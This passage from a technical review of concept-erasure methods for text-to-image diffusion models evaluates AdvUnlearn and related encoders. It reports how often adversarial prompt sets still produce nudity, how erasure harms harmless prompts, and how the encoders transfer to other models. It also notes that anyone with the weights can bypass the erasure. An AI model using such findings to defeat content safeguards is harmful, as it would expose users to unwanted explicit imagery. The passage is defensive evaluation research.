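| Concept words only | 28.30% | 0.00% | 6.99% | 42.89 | 30.88 |
| All tokens | 1.20% | 0.00% | 2.21% | 46.50 | 30.65 |
| All tokens, stronger preservation | 11.20% | 0.00% | 3.68% | 42.63 | 30.97 |

(CLIP score is on a 100-point scale here. The FIDs are high because they come from only 1,000 images; TEA's FID was 13.96 on 5,000.)

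Of the 1,000 MMA-Diffusion attacks, 283 succeeded when the training covered only the concept words, compared with 12 when it covered all tokens. The narrower training also did less damage to harmless images, which may mean it was a weaker edit. The last row suggests that this is only part of the explanation, because that version has almost the same FID and CLIP score as the one trained on concept words but let through well under half as many MMA-Diffusion attacks. All versions stopped every Ring-A-Bell prompt, so those results can't be used to compare them.

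Aligning every token also has a practical advantage, because a sentence can describe a concept without naming it, and then no particular word is the right one to align.

AdvUnlearn doesn't have to choose which tokens to cover, because its loss compares noise predictions, which depend on all 77 of the encoder's vectors. The same is true when AdvUnlearn or ESD trains the U-Net. The experiment therefore helps explain why an edit aimed at one word leaves gaps, but it isn't a reason to prefer the encoder to the U-Net.

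### How separable concept and safe prompts remain

Farashah and colleagues also looked inside the encoder to see whether training had made concept prompts and safe prompts more alike. At each layer, they averaged the vectors of a prompt's tokens and trained a simple linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier makes an error on a share ε of new prompts, the separability is

$$\text{PAD}=2(1-2\varepsilon).$$

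PAD, or proxy A-distance, is 2 for a perfect classifier, 1 for one with a 25% error, and 0 for one that guesses. They averaged the result over ten random splits of the prompts into training and test halves.

In the original encoder, nude prompts were separable from safe prompts about similar scenes at every layer. TEA reduced the PAD between the two groups at every transformer layer, most of all in the final ones. The PAD between nude prompts and unrelated COCO captions, measured as a control, stayed close to 2. TEA had therefore brought nude prompts closer to safe prompts about similar scenes without making all prompts look alike.

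The result fits with the finding in HiRM that the final layers are a good place to apply the loss. It also shows that causal tracing doesn't find every layer that carries information about a concept. A linear classifier could detect nudity at every layer, while tracing had identified only one layer for the attributes it was used to study.

Separability isn't a good guide to robustness, though. DES, the other encoder method measured, reduced PAD less than TEA did, but the two had almost the same average ASR on ready-made prompts, 1.18% and 1.14%. A linear classifier on averaged vectors is also a poor stand-in for the U-Net, which receives each token's vector separately and can combine them in much more complicated ways. Farashah and colleagues didn't measure AdvUnlearn's encoder, so we don't know whether it separates the two kinds of prompt more or less than TEA's.

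### A bound on what prompts can do

The most general argument for the encoder is that it forms a bottleneck between prompt and image. If two prompts give the same vectors, the denoiser receives the same input from both. Farashah and colleagues use this to bound how often an erased model will still produce the concept.

Let z = T_φ(p) be the encoder's output for a prompt p, and let r(z) be the probability, over the random starting noise, that the denoiser turns z into an image that shows the concept. The function r stays fixed because encoder training leaves the denoiser alone. Averaging it over concept prompts and over safe prompts gives the two risks

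$$R_c=\mathbb{E}_{p\sim P_c}\big[r(T_\varphi(p))\big],\qquad R_s=\mathbb{E}_{p\sim P_s}\big[r(T_\varphi(p))\big].$$

The divergence d between the two sets of vectors measures how well the best yes-or-no classifier η from some class H can tell them apart:

$$d=2\sup_{\eta\in H}\Big|\Pr_{p\sim P_s}[\eta(z)=1]-\Pr_{p\sim P_c}[\eta(z)=1]\Big| .$$

It ranges from 0 to 2, like PAD, which is an estimate of it. The bound is then

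$$R_c\le R_s+\tfrac12 d .$$

It requires H to contain every classifier that answers "yes" when r(z) exceeds some threshold t between 0 and 1. The proof is short. Any number r between 0 and 1 equals the length of the interval of thresholds below it, so its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[r(z)]=\int_0^1\Pr[r(z)>t]\,dt .$$

Subtracting this expression for safe prompts from the one for concept prompts gives

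$$R_c-R_s=\int_0^1\Big(\Pr_{P_c}[r(z)>t]-\Pr_{P_s}[r(z)>t]\Big)dt .$$

For each t, the difference in brackets is the gap of one threshold classifier. No classifier in H has a gap larger than d/2, so the integral over an interval of length 1 can't exceed d/2 either.

In a made-up example, the encoder's outputs fall into three groups.

| Chance that the image shows the concept | Share of safe prompts | Share of concept prompts |
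|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 10% |

The risk on safe prompts is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, and on concept prompts it is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.14. The best classifier outputs "yes" for the lower two rows, which contain 20% of concept prompts and 4% of safe ones. The gap is 0.16, so d is 0.32 and the bound is 0.02 + 0.16 = 0.18, which is above the true risk of 0.14.

The bound supports training an encoder both to make concept prompts resemble safe ones and to keep safe prompts safe. But it is too loose to explain the low attack rates. If a classifier is wrong 25% of the time, d is about 1, and the bound only guarantees a risk below roughly 50%. To guarantee a risk at most 1 percentage point above that of safe prompts, even the best classifier in the theorem's class H would have to be wrong at least 49.5% of the time. H is much richer than the class of linear classifiers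 used to measure PAD.

Farashah and colleagues also prove that their training has an equilibrium where the two sets of vectors have the same distribution, so d is zero. The proof assumes a second network that can represent any function and an encoder flexible enough to match the distributions while preserving safe prompts. They don't prove that a short training run reaches this equilibrium.

### Prompts outside the training distribution

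A larger gap for robustness is that the bound concerns an average over the concept prompts in P_c, and an attacker doesn't draw prompts at random. If one concept prompt in 10,000 still produces the concept 90% of the time and the rest never do, the average risk is only 0.009%, but an attacker who finds that prompt will succeed on 90% of attempts on average.

The inequality does hold for any other distribution Q, including one made up of adversarial prompts:

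$$R_Q\le R_s+\tfrac12\,d(P_s,Q).$$

But training reduces the divergence for the prompts it uses, which for nudity in TEA were 250 pairs of sentences. The proof doesn't guarantee a small divergence for strings of odd tokens or learned embeddings, so experiments are needed to test whether the protection extends to them.

Those experiments are encouraging for some encoder methods, but training the encoder doesn't guarantee robustness. TEA, DES and AdvUnlearn almost always withstood the ready-made nudity prompts, while Safe-CLIP, which also fine-tunes the text encoder, had an average ASR of 55.96% on them. Changing the U-Net can also give a low ASR. SalUn, which does this, had an ASR of 4.03% on the same prompts, though with much worse images.

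In the white-box test on ten erased celebrities, AdvUnlearn did far better than ESD, and the other encoder methods, TEA and DES, also did well. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 2 of 50 images against TEA and 3 against DES, but on 19 against GLoCE, which adds small modules to the denoiser. This is consistent with the bottleneck argument, but the methods also differ in their losses and training data. The U-Net results of AEGIS on nudity show that a different loss can eliminate the encoder's advantage.

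### The denoiser still knows the concept

The bottleneck protects a model only against people who reach it through prompts. Training the encoder changes the vectors a prompt produces, but the denoiser can still generate everything it could before. Anyone who controls the model's weights or internal inputs can bypass the trained encoder, so the bound doesn't apply to them.

Information already inside the U-Net can be enough to determine which objects appear in the image. Basu and colleagues showed this by restoring one U-Net layer's activations from a clean run and replacing the prompt's vectors with noise in all later cross-attention layers. In their examples, the objects from the original prompt still appeared. The paper gives pictures but no success rate.

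This limit matters mostly for models that anyone can download, where erasure would also have to remove the denoiser's ability to generate the concept. Training the denoiser doesn't ensure this either, as Lu and colleagues found when they recovered concepts from ESD models.

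## What happens to harmless prompts

AdvUnlearn's text encoder processes every prompt, so training it to block nudity can also change the image for a harmless prompt such as "two dogs on a beach". The usual average metrics, FID and CLIP score, show little harm, but more detailed tests show a larger loss. The images still look realistic and usually show the main object, but they more often contain the wrong number of objects, leave out a second object or ignore parts of a long description.

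### FID and CLIP score

Zhang and colleagues measured image quality on 10,000 captions drawn at random from COCO.

| Erased concept | AdvUnlearn, FID | AdvUnlearn, CLIP score | ESD, FID | ESD, CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.70 | 0.311 | 16.70 | 0.311 |
| Nudity | 19.34 | 0.290 | 18.18 | 0.302 |
| Van Gogh's style | 16.96 | 0.308 | 18.71 | 0.304 |
| Church | 18.06 | 0.305 | 20.95 | 0.300 |
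| Parachute | 17.78 | 0.306 | 21.40 | 0.299 |
| Tench | 17.26 | 0.307 | 18.12 | 0.301 |
| Garbage truck | 17.92 | 0.305 | 24.81 | 0.290 |

For Van Gogh's style and the four objects, AdvUnlearn raises FID by at most 1.36 and lowers CLIP score by at most 0.006. It does less damage than ESD on all five, despite being much more robust. For nudity, however, FID rises by 2.64 and CLIP score falls by 0.021, more than twice the fall under ESD.

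AdvUnlearn lowers the CLIP score by 0.021, which is 7% of the original score. But EraseDiff still scores 0.180, even though it produces much the same picture for every prompt. If a model that ignores its prompt scores roughly 0.180, AdvUnlearn has lost about 16% of the range between that score and the original.

The CLIP score dropped noticeably in two re-tests. Farashah and colleagues measured a fall from 31.45 to 29.17 on a 100-point scale, and of the ten other erasure methods they tested on Stable Diffusion v1.4, only SalUn scored lower. Yousaf and colleagues measured a fall from 26.5 to 23.9.

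Both measures miss some kinds of damage. FID doesn't use the prompts, so it would stay the same if someone reassigned all 10,000 images to the wrong captions. CLIP score does use the prompt, but it can miss wrong details. Yousaf and colleagues show this with DES, whose images scored about 0.30 in every category of prompt, although far more of the food images were wrong than before.

COCO's captions describe everyday photographs and rarely name a painter, so an average score over them would hardly change if erasing Van Gogh also damaged the model's ability to produce images in Cézanne's style.

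### Counts, second objects and long descriptions

TIFA has 4,081 prompts, each with a list of questions about the image, such as how many dogs there are or what colour the vase is. Yousaf and colleagues generated one image per prompt using the AdvUnlearn encoder that erases nudity, then had Qwen-3-32B, a model that can read images, answer the 25,829 questions. The score is the percentage of correct answers.

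| Type of question | Original model | AdvUnlearn | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 58.0 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| Counting | 63.6 | 44.5 | 19.1 |
| Activities | 68.2 | 49.9 | 18.3 |
| Food | 84.1 | 68.7 | 15.4 |
| Colours | 79.9 | 64.6 | 15.3 |
| Animals | 82.8 | 69.6 | 13.2 |
| Objects | 78.9 | 67.1 | 11.8 |
| Other attributes | 79.6 | 68.0 | 11.6 |
| Spatial relations | 52.9 | 41.9 | 11.0 |
| Locations | 89.8 | 79.7 | 10.1 |
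| Materials | 83.7 | 74.6 | 9.1 |
| Average | 76.3 | 63.1 | 13.2 |

With more than 4,000 images, the average has a sampling error of only about a point, so the 13.2-point drop is too large to be chance. The drop may understate the damage, because two thirds of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, and a model that ignored the prompt would still get many of them right.

GenEval, a smaller test with 553 prompts, gives a milder result. AdvUnlearn averages 54.2, compared with 60.8 for the original model, and most of the loss is in two of the four skills.

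| GenEval task | Original model | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 98.1 | 96.3 |
| One object with a given colour | 73.4 | 72.9 |
| A given number of objects | 36.9 | 27.2 |
| Two different objects | 34.9 | 20.5 |

The colour result seems to contradict TIFA, where the score on colour questions fell by 15 points, but the prompts probably explain the difference. A GenEval colour prompt has a single object (e.g. "a photo of a yellow carrot"), while many TIFA prompts describe a scene with several. If an object is missing from the picture, the question about its colour fails too. In another test, T2I-CompBench++, colour prompts mostly combine two objects, and AdvUnlearn's colour score fell by about half, from 0.37 to 0.19. Its score for generating the right number of objects fell from 0.45 to 0.21.

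GenEval may also favour AdvUnlearn. GenEval's prompts begin with "a photo of" and use COCO's object classes, as do the 243 prompts in AdvUnlearn's retain set, so training directly protects something very close to GenEval's easiest task. This could be why AdvUnlearn beats STEREO on GenEval but loses to it on TIFA. It would also fit the pattern of the losses, since no retain prompt describes three of the same object, two different objects or an activity.

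The loss is even larger on long prompts. Yousaf and colleagues took 100 harmless prompts from DPG-Bench, averaging 66 words, and used GPT-4o to score the images. The original model scored 56.1 and AdvUnlearn scored 34.0, almost two fifths lower. DES and STEREO both scored about 44.5. Even the original model did poorly, possibly because prompts of this length are close to or beyond the encoder's limit of 77 tokens.

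These tests cover only the nudity encoder. Judging by their FID and CLIP scores, the style and object encoders probably lose less on everyday scenes, but they have a different problem.

### Neighbours of the erased concept

Erasing a concept can also damage the concepts most like it. Amara, Humayun and colleagues introduced the EraseBench benchmark to measure this (*Erasing More Than Intended?*, 2025). For example, they erased "cat" and then prompted for tigers and cheetahs. For each concept, they wrote more than ten prompts with the help of a language model, generated ten images per prompt and classified the images with CLIP. In these tests, AdvUnlearn kept its default COCO retain set.

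| Relation to the erased concept | Example | Original model | AdvUnlearn | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-looking object | cat, tiger | 85.0% | 64.3% | 65.9% |
| Painter with a similar style | Van Gogh, Cézanne | 69.0% | 27.4% | 40.3% |
| Member of the same group | goldfish, koi | 92.1% | 60.1% | – |
| Other half of a familiar pair | sun, moon | 88.5% | 64.6% | 70.6% |

The percentages are the shares of images in which CLIP recognised the related concept, which should have survived.

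Harmless prompts that name painters suffer most. Across the 15 painters whom Amara and colleagues erased, CLIP recognised similar painters well under half as often as before. An average over COCO captions does not show this loss. When Zhang and colleagues erased Van Gogh, FID rose by only 0.26, the smallest change of any concept they erased.

Most of the other methods have the same weakness. Receler scored 22.8% on similar painters, lower than AdvUnlearn. UCE, which edits the U-Net's cross-attention weights directly, scored 61.0% on similar painters and 82.7% on similar objects, but it erased less. When the erased concept was an object, CLIP still recognised it in 41.8% of UCE's images, compared with 8.7% of AdvUnlearn's.

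The ESD loss is a likely cause. It pushes the model's prediction away from everything the word "cat" adds, and much of that, such as fur, whiskers and head shape, also belongs to tigers. The retain set could counteract this, but only for concepts close to the ones it contains, so prompts like "a photo of" followed by an everyday object do little to preserve Cézanne's style.

The same reasoning may explain why faces are missing from some of AdvUnlearn's pictures of erased celebrities. After Farashah and colleagues erased one person, only 70.8% of the images showed a face, so the erasure often also removed a harmless part of the request, that the picture show a person.

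Erasure methods can avoid most of this side effect. ESD, which uses the same loss on the U-Net, produced a face in 66.0% to 73.6% of images, but UCE and GLoCE produced one in more than 98%. TEA, which steers concept prompts towards safe ones about a similar scene, produced one in at least 96.8%. A celebrity's name adds both a human face and that person's features to the prediction, and the ESD loss reverses both.

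Erasing celebrities also affected images of people who had not been erased. Farashah and colleagues prompted the models for 100 other celebrities and found that fewer of them remained recognisable with AdvUnlearn than with TEA, whether one, five or ten people had been erased.

Some of Zhang's example images show the more desirable behaviour, where the model still draws the rest of the prompt. With garbage trucks erased, "garbage truck in a parking lot" gave a parking lot, and with parachutes erased, "parachute in a desert landscape" gave a desert. "Baby tench in a pond" gave a human baby in a pond, which at least matches the remaining words. These are selected examples, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

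### How far the images move

A stricter standard requires an erased model to draw nearly the same picture as the original model for any harmless prompt. Hu and colleagues tested this by giving both models the same prompt and starting noise, then comparing the two images with LPIPS, which measures the distance between the features an image-recognition network computes for each image. Identical images score zero, and higher scores mean the images look less alike.

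The harmless prompts consisted of 1,000 each from COCO, Google's Conceptual Captions, and Civitai, a website where people share prompts for image generators.

| Prompts | AdvUnlearn | ESD | Stable Diffusion v2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.512 | 0.502 | 0.640 |
| Conceptual Captions | 0.594 | 0.507 | 0.646 |
| Civitai | 0.669 | 0.510 | 0.669 |

AdvUnlearn changed the images about as much as ESD on COCO and clearly more on the other two sets. The last column shows Stable Diffusion v2.1, a separately trained model with a different text encoder. Hu and colleagues included this model as an example of retraining on filtered data. On the Civitai prompts, using AdvUnlearn's encoder changed the images as much as switching to v2.1.

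The images changed least on COCO, the set that most resembles AdvUnlearn's retain prompts. ESD, which has no retain set, scored almost the same on all three sources. This suggests that AdvUnlearn protects harmless prompts less well when they are less like the ones it trained on. Civitai prompts may also describe people more often, which would put them closer to nudity, but Hu and colleagues don't break the results down by subject.

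LPIPS measures change, not quality. If the original model draws a brown dog facing left and the erased model draws an equally good one facing right, the score is still high. TIFA is more relevant to someone who only wants a decent picture, while LPIPS is more relevant to a company that wants to replace a model without its customers noticing.

Changing the encoder doesn't always alter the pictures this much. SafeText, the encoder method of Hu and colleagues, scored between 0.206 and 0.218 on the three sets. It was trained on harmless prompts from Civitai, which gives it an advantage on prompts from that site, but its score on COCO was just as low.

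### Contraction of the embedding space

Yousaf and colleagues look for the cause of the TIFA losses in the encoder's output. They represent each prompt by one vector, scaled to length 1, and report that after erasure the vectors of harmless prompts move closer together and each prompt's neighbours change. They call this combination semantic collapse.

The first change has a simple measure. For B harmless prompts with vectors z₁ to z_B and mean z̄, the spread is the average squared distance from the mean, and the spread ratio compares the trained encoder with the original:

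$$S=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left\|z_i-\bar z\right\|_2^2,\qquad R_s=\frac{S_{\text{trained}}}{S_{\text{original}}} .$$

A ratio below 1 means that the vectors have moved closer together. Suppose that the original encoder gives "two dogs" the vector (1, 0) and "three dogs" the vector (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each vector's squared distance from it is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the spread is 0.5. After training, "two dogs" has moved to (0.96, 0.28) and "three dogs" has not moved. The mean is now (0.48, 0.64), and each vector's squared distance from it is 0.48² + 0.36² = 0.36. The ratio is 0.36/0.5 = 0.72.

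Yousaf and colleagues give the same figure for AdvUnlearn, although one of their tables has 0.71. In the example, the angle between the two prompts' vectors has shrunk from 90° to about 74°. The U-Net can still distinguish them, but the difference it relies on is smaller, and it was trained to generate images from vectors that were further apart.

Spread alone can miss serious damage, since it would not change if training swapped the vectors for "dog" and "teapot". The second measure therefore lists each prompt's K nearest neighbours before and after training, and divides the number of prompts on both lists by the number on at least one. If K is 5 and three neighbours are on both lists, the lists contain seven different prompts, and the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. AdvUnlearn's average overlap is 0.50, so roughly a third of a prompt's nearest neighbours changed on average.

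Two comparisons support a link with image quality. Across methods that train the encoder, a lower spread ratio goes with a lower TIFA score. DES has a ratio of 0.80 and a score of 71.6, while AdvUnlearn has 0.72 and 63.1. Within DES, TIFA scores fell most for the question types whose prompts had contracted most. Food, for example, had a ratio of 0.68 and lost 13 points. Across all question types, TIFA loss had a correlation of −0.86 with spread ratio and −0.90 with neighbour overlap.

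The correlations are strong, but they don't establish that contraction causes the errors. Only a handful of methods train the encoder, and they differ in their loss functions and training data as well as in their spread. A method that changes the encoder more could easily reduce both the spread and the TIFA score without one causing the other. The comparison across question types has only eleven points and covers only DES. AdvUnlearn shows a different pattern, with larger drops on shapes, counting and activities than on food.

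Other results in the same paper show that contraction can't be the only cause of such errors. MACE edits the U-Net's cross-attention layers and leaves the text encoder unchanged, so the prompt vectors haven't contracted at all, yet it scored 62.6 on TIFA, slightly below AdvUnlearn. Neighbour overlap doesn't explain the TIFA gap between the two encoder methods either. DES has an overlap of 0.52 and AdvUnlearn 0.50, but DES scored 8.5 points higher.

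### Two added loss terms

Better evidence comes from an intervention. Yousaf and colleagues took DES and added two terms to its loss, one against each change. They call the result SAGE. The first term penalises the encoder only when the spread falls below the original:

$$L_{\text{spread}}=\max\left(0,\ S_{\text{original}}-S_{\text{trained}}\right).$$

The second protects the neighbourhoods. For each harmless prompt, it takes the 15 most similar prompts according to the original encoder, and it compares how similar each pair is before and after training:

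$$L_{\text{neighbour}}=1-\frac{1}{|\mathcal K|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal K}\tilde s_{\text{trained}}(i,j)\,\tilde s_{\text{original}}(i,j).$$

Here 𝒦 is the set of these pairs, and s̃ is the cosine similarity of a pair after rescaling all the similarities to mean 0 and variance 1. The sum divided by the number of pairs is the correlation between the old and new similarities, so the loss is zero when they agree perfectly. Existing losses usually penalize each harmless prompt for moving away from its old position. If every prompt drifts slightly in a different direction, such a loss stays small even though the order of the neighbours may change.

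Some of the old neighbourhoods reflect how close a harmless prompt is to nudity, so protecting them carries a risk. SAGE therefore adds the original vector for "nudity" to each trained vector before computing the new similarities. Without this step, the average ASR in a smaller test rose from 1.1% to 4.3%, and the ASR on Ring-A-Bell prompts from 2.8% to 14.0%.

| Terms added to DES | TIFA | CLIP score | Average ASR |
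|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 25.5 | 1.0% |
| Spread | 74.5 | 26.2 | 1.1% |
| Neighbours | 76.0 | 26.2 | 1.7% |
| Both (SAGE) | 75.4 | 26.4 | 1.2% |

Each term recovers most of what DES lost, and SAGE comes within a point of the original model's 76.3. SAGE also scores 59.8 on GenEval, against 60.8 for the original, and 53.0 on the long prompts, with a spread ratio of 0.96. These results make it more plausible that changes in the embedding space cause some of the errors, at least in DES. But both terms also generally keep the encoder closer to its original state, and Yousaf and colleagues don't compare them with a plain penalty of similar strength, such as one on the change in the weights.

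The neighbour term alone gives the highest TIFA score, so the spread term may not be needed for image quality. The spread term may improve safety, since adding it lowers the average attack success rate (ASR) from 1.7% to 1.2%, but a difference that small may not mean much. These rates come mostly from ready-made prompts.

Yousaf and colleagues built only on DES, so it is an open question whether the same remedy would work for AdvUnlearn. Both terms need only the encoder's output for harmless prompts, so they would be easy to add to AdvUnlearn's loss. But AdvUnlearn starts from a lower TIFA score and trains against a new adversarial prompt at every update, and its ESD loss acts on noise predictions instead of prompt vectors. The two terms might therefore conflict more with erasure than they do in DES, and AdvUnlearn could lose some of its robustness, as it did when Zhang's team gave the retain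 term more weight.

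## Using the trained encoder in other diffusion models

A plug-in encoder is a text encoder trained with one diffusion model and then used in another without further training. If this works well, a single training run can protect many models. AdvUnlearn's nudity encoder, trained with Stable Diffusion v1.4, keeps nearly all its effect in the very similar v1.5. In two models that other developers had fine-tuned, it cuts the attack success rate (ASR) by only a third to a half.

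### What the receiving model needs

A trained encoder works in another diffusion model only if that model's denoiser accepts vectors of the same size and has learned to use similar ones. The U-Net of Stable Diffusion v1 takes 768 numbers per token and that of v2.1 takes 1,024, so an encoder from one doesn't fit the other. Two encoders with the same layers but separate training would give the same word unrelated vectors, and the U-Net would produce nonsense images from the unfamiliar ones, so the new encoder's weights must also be close to those of the encoder that the denoiser was trained with. AdvUnlearn meets this condition in the v1 family because it starts from the original CLIP weights and changes them in small steps.

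| Model | Text encoders | Where an encoder trained with v1.4 fits |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | The only encoder |
| DreamShaper, Protogen | CLIP ViT-L/14 | The only encoder |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | OpenCLIP | Nowhere |
| SDXL | Two CLIP-type encoders | One of two |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP ViT-L/14, CLIP ViT-bigG/14, T5-XXL | One of three |
| FLUX.1-dev | CLIP ViT-L/14, T5-XXL | One of two |
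| DeepFloyd | T5 | Nowhere |

ViT-L/14 and ViT-bigG/14 are two sizes of CLIP. If a model has several text encoders and only one is replaced, the others can still pass the concept to the denoiser.

Even a perfect fit doesn't guarantee erasure, because AdvUnlearn's loss depends on the U-Net used in training. Write U for that U-Net, U′ for the one in the receiving model and h for the trained encoder's vectors for a nudity prompt. The triangle inequality gives

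$$\left\|U'(z_t,h,t)-\epsilon_{\text{target}}\right\|\le\left\|U(z_t,h,t)-\epsilon_{\text{target}}\right\|+\left\|U'(z_t,h,t)-U(z_t,h,t)\right\| .$$

Training reduces the first term on the right. The second term measures how differently the two U-Nets respond to the same vectors, and the training does not control it. The erasure carries over if this term is small, but if it is large, the receiving model may generate nudity again or something else entirely.

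### Stable Diffusion v1.5, DreamShaper and Protogen

Zhang and colleagues placed the encoder trained to erase nudity in three other models and measured the attack success rate (ASR) with UnlearnDiffAtk. Two of these models, DreamShaper and Protogen, are versions of Stable Diffusion v1 that independent developers fine-tuned and shared online.

| Receiving model | ASR, own encoder | ASR, AdvUnlearn's encoder | Relative reduction | FID | Rise in FID |
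|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% | 83% | 16.86 → 19.27 | 2.41 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% | 32% | 23.01 → 27.40 | 4.39 |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% | 48% | 20.63 → 24.47 | 3.84 |

The relative reduction is the fall in ASR divided by its starting value, which for DreamShaper is (90.14 − 61.27)/90.14, or 32%.

The encoder works at least as well in v1.5 as in v1.4, where ASR was 21.13%. The difference of about seven prompts is only one standard error, so it doesn't show that the encoder works better in v1.5. FID rises by about the same amount in both models.

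The protection is much weaker in the other two models, DreamShaper and Protogen. The percentages for DreamShaper correspond to 128 successful attacks out of 142 with its own encoder and 87 with AdvUnlearn's, so attacks still succeed on about three prompts in five. For Protogen, successes fall from 118 to 61. The gap between the two models with AdvUnlearn's encoder is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

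Image quality also suffers more in these models, at least by FID. DreamShaper gets the least protection and has the largest rise in FID. But the CLIP score falls by only 0.017 in DreamShaper and 0.016 in Protogen, compared with 0.022 in v1.5, so the swap doesn't seem to harm the fine-tuned models' ability to follow harmless prompts any more than it harms v1.5's.

### Why fine-tuned models may benefit less

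Zhang and colleagues attribute the good result in v1.5 to its similarity to v1.4 and call DreamShaper and Protogen dissimilar. Their explanation is plausible, but they don't measure how much any of these models differs from v1.4, and three receiving models are too few to establish a trend.

Fine-tuning could weaken the encoder's effect in at least two ways, though both are conjecture. One is by changing the U-Net. DreamShaper's developer never trained the U-Net on AdvUnlearn's altered vectors, so its response to them could change unchecked. If the fine-tuning images also contained many lightly dressed people, the U-Net might need a weaker cue to draw bare skin.

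DreamShaper's developer may also have fine-tuned the text encoder. Replacing it would then discard those changes and separate the U-Net from the encoder it was trained with. This could explain part of the rise in FID even if erasure did no extra damage. Putting the original v1.4 encoder into DreamShaper would separate the two explanations, because any change in FID or ASR would then come from losing DreamShaper's own encoder. The 2024 paper doesn't include this control.

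Yin and colleagues trained an encoder on v1.4 with their method, S-GRACE, and placed it in the same three models. The ranking was similar, and the losses were smaller.

| Receiving model | ASR, AdvUnlearn's encoder | ASR, S-GRACE's encoder | Relative reduction, S-GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 16.20% | 22.70% | 76% |
| DreamShaper | 61.27% | 43.97% | 51% |
| Protogen | 42.96% | 23.24% | 72% |

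DreamShaper is again the hardest to protect, which suggests that something about it makes transfer difficult. But S-GRACE's encoder works almost as well in Protogen as in v1.5. A developer's fine-tuning therefore doesn't always weaken protection much, and the loss seems to depend on both how the encoder was trained and which model receives it.

Some of the S-GRACE results are odd. The starting ASRs match those in the 2024 paper to two decimal places, so Yin and colleagues probably took them from there. Their encoder also behaves differently in v1.4 and v1.5, although the two models are so similar. ASR is 12.68% in v1.4 and 22.70% in v1.5, while the CLIP score, on a 100-point scale, falls by 1.90 in v1.4 and only 0.64 in v1.5. One would expect a milder encoder to erase less and do less damage, so the transfer test may have used a different training run or setting. FID even improved slightly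 in all three receiving models.

Lighter fine-tuning may be less of a problem. Lee and colleagues placed their HiRM encoder in a model whose U-Net had been fine-tuned with LoRA to produce more attractive images. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Lee and colleagues report that the encoder still suppressed the erased concept and that images for unrelated prompts stayed good.

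### From Stable Diffusion 3.5 to FLUX

The 2024 paper tests only models in the Stable Diffusion v1 family. AdvUnlearn's encoder is harder to transfer to newer generators because they combine CLIP with T5. In FLUX.1-dev, CLIP supplies a single vector that summarises the prompt, and T5 supplies the sequence of token vectors. AdvUnlearn's encoder could replace only CLIP.

When Lee and colleagues put their concept-erased CLIP encoder into FLUX.1-dev and left T5 unchanged, the model generated nearly 50% less nudity, and its CLIP score on harmless captions stayed the same. Diff-QuickFix had only a limited effect in FLUX. Some remaining nudity is to be expected, since T5 still passes on the full prompt.

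The strongest transfer result comes from Farashah and colleagues. They used TEA to train the three text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, then replaced both encoders in FLUX.1-dev with two of them, CLIP ViT-L/14 and T5-XXL, without further training. On three sets of ready-made adversarial prompts, average ASR fell from 66.24% to 24.51%, a relative reduction of 63%. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA reduced it from 42.79% to 7.49%, a relative reduction of 82%.

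Almost all of that loss comes from the Ring-A-Bell prompts, where the relative reduction is only 33% in FLUX but 83% in Stable Diffusion 3.5. On MMA-Diffusion and P4D, the reductions in FLUX are 82% and 77%, close to the 88% and 77% in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

The average attack success rate (ASR) gives the smaller prompt sets a lot of influence because each of the three sets counts for a third. The published percentages are consistent with 1,000 prompts for MMA-Diffusion, 121 for P4D and only 79 for Ring-A-Bell. If every prompt counted equally, ASR would fall from about 67% to about 15%.

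TEA's result isn't direct evidence for AdvUnlearn, because the two methods train the encoder differently. TEA's loss uses only the encoder's output, so the training doesn't fit the encoder to a particular denoiser. Training for Stable Diffusion 3.5 means little more than starting from that model's encoders and choosing suitable settings. TEA moves the vectors of nudity prompts towards those of safe prompts, which any denoiser that uses the same encoder should turn into safe images, while AdvUnlearn fits its vectors to one U-Net. This difference might help TEA transfer better, but nobody has compared the two in the same receiving model.

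In their FLUX test, Farashah and colleagues didn't attack the combined model with a search that uses its own parameters, and they give no FID or CLIP score for it on harmless prompts. We therefore know much less about its robustness and image quality than about those of AdvUnlearn in v1.5.

### How much nudity is left in FLUX

The ASRs above come from NudeNet, which flagged 48.10% of the images from Ring-A-Bell prompts after transfer. Because some of the flagged images showed clothed people, Farashah and colleagues re-rated all the images with LlavaGuard. They counted an attack as successful only if LlavaGuard rated the image unsafe in a category for nudity or sexually explicit content.

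| Prompt set | NudeNet, FLUX | NudeNet, with TEA | LlavaGuard, FLUX | LlavaGuard, with TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 67.90% | 12.20% | 11.50% | 0.30% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.15% | 48.10% | 46.84% | 16.46% |
| P4D | 58.68% | 13.22% | 20.66% | 0.83% |
| Average | 66.24% | 24.51% | 26.33% | 5.86% |

On Ring-A-Bell, the percentages mean that NudeNet flagged 38 of the 79 images and LlavaGuard flagged 13. At least 25 images therefore count as erasure failures with NudeNet but not with LlavaGuard.

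Farashah and colleagues consider LlavaGuard the better measure here because it doesn't rate an image of a clothed person unsafe just for bare shoulders. They also suggest that FLUX's higher resolution and more realistic skin may trigger NudeNet more often. Both points are reasonable, and the paper's images support them.

But LlavaGuard could also miss real nudity. It flagged few of the original FLUX model's images from MMA-Diffusion prompts, although these prompts are designed to produce nudity. FLUX may draw little nudity in response to them, or LlavaGuard may be too lenient. The examples in the paper are images that NudeNet flagged, which can reveal NudeNet's false alarms but not LlavaGuard's misses. Having people label a random sample of the images would help settle the question.

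With both detectors, the transfer clearly reduces detected nudity on every prompt set, though the amount that remains depends on the detector. The average falls by 78% with LlavaGuard and 63% with NudeNet. Ring-A-Bell is the hardest set with either detector.

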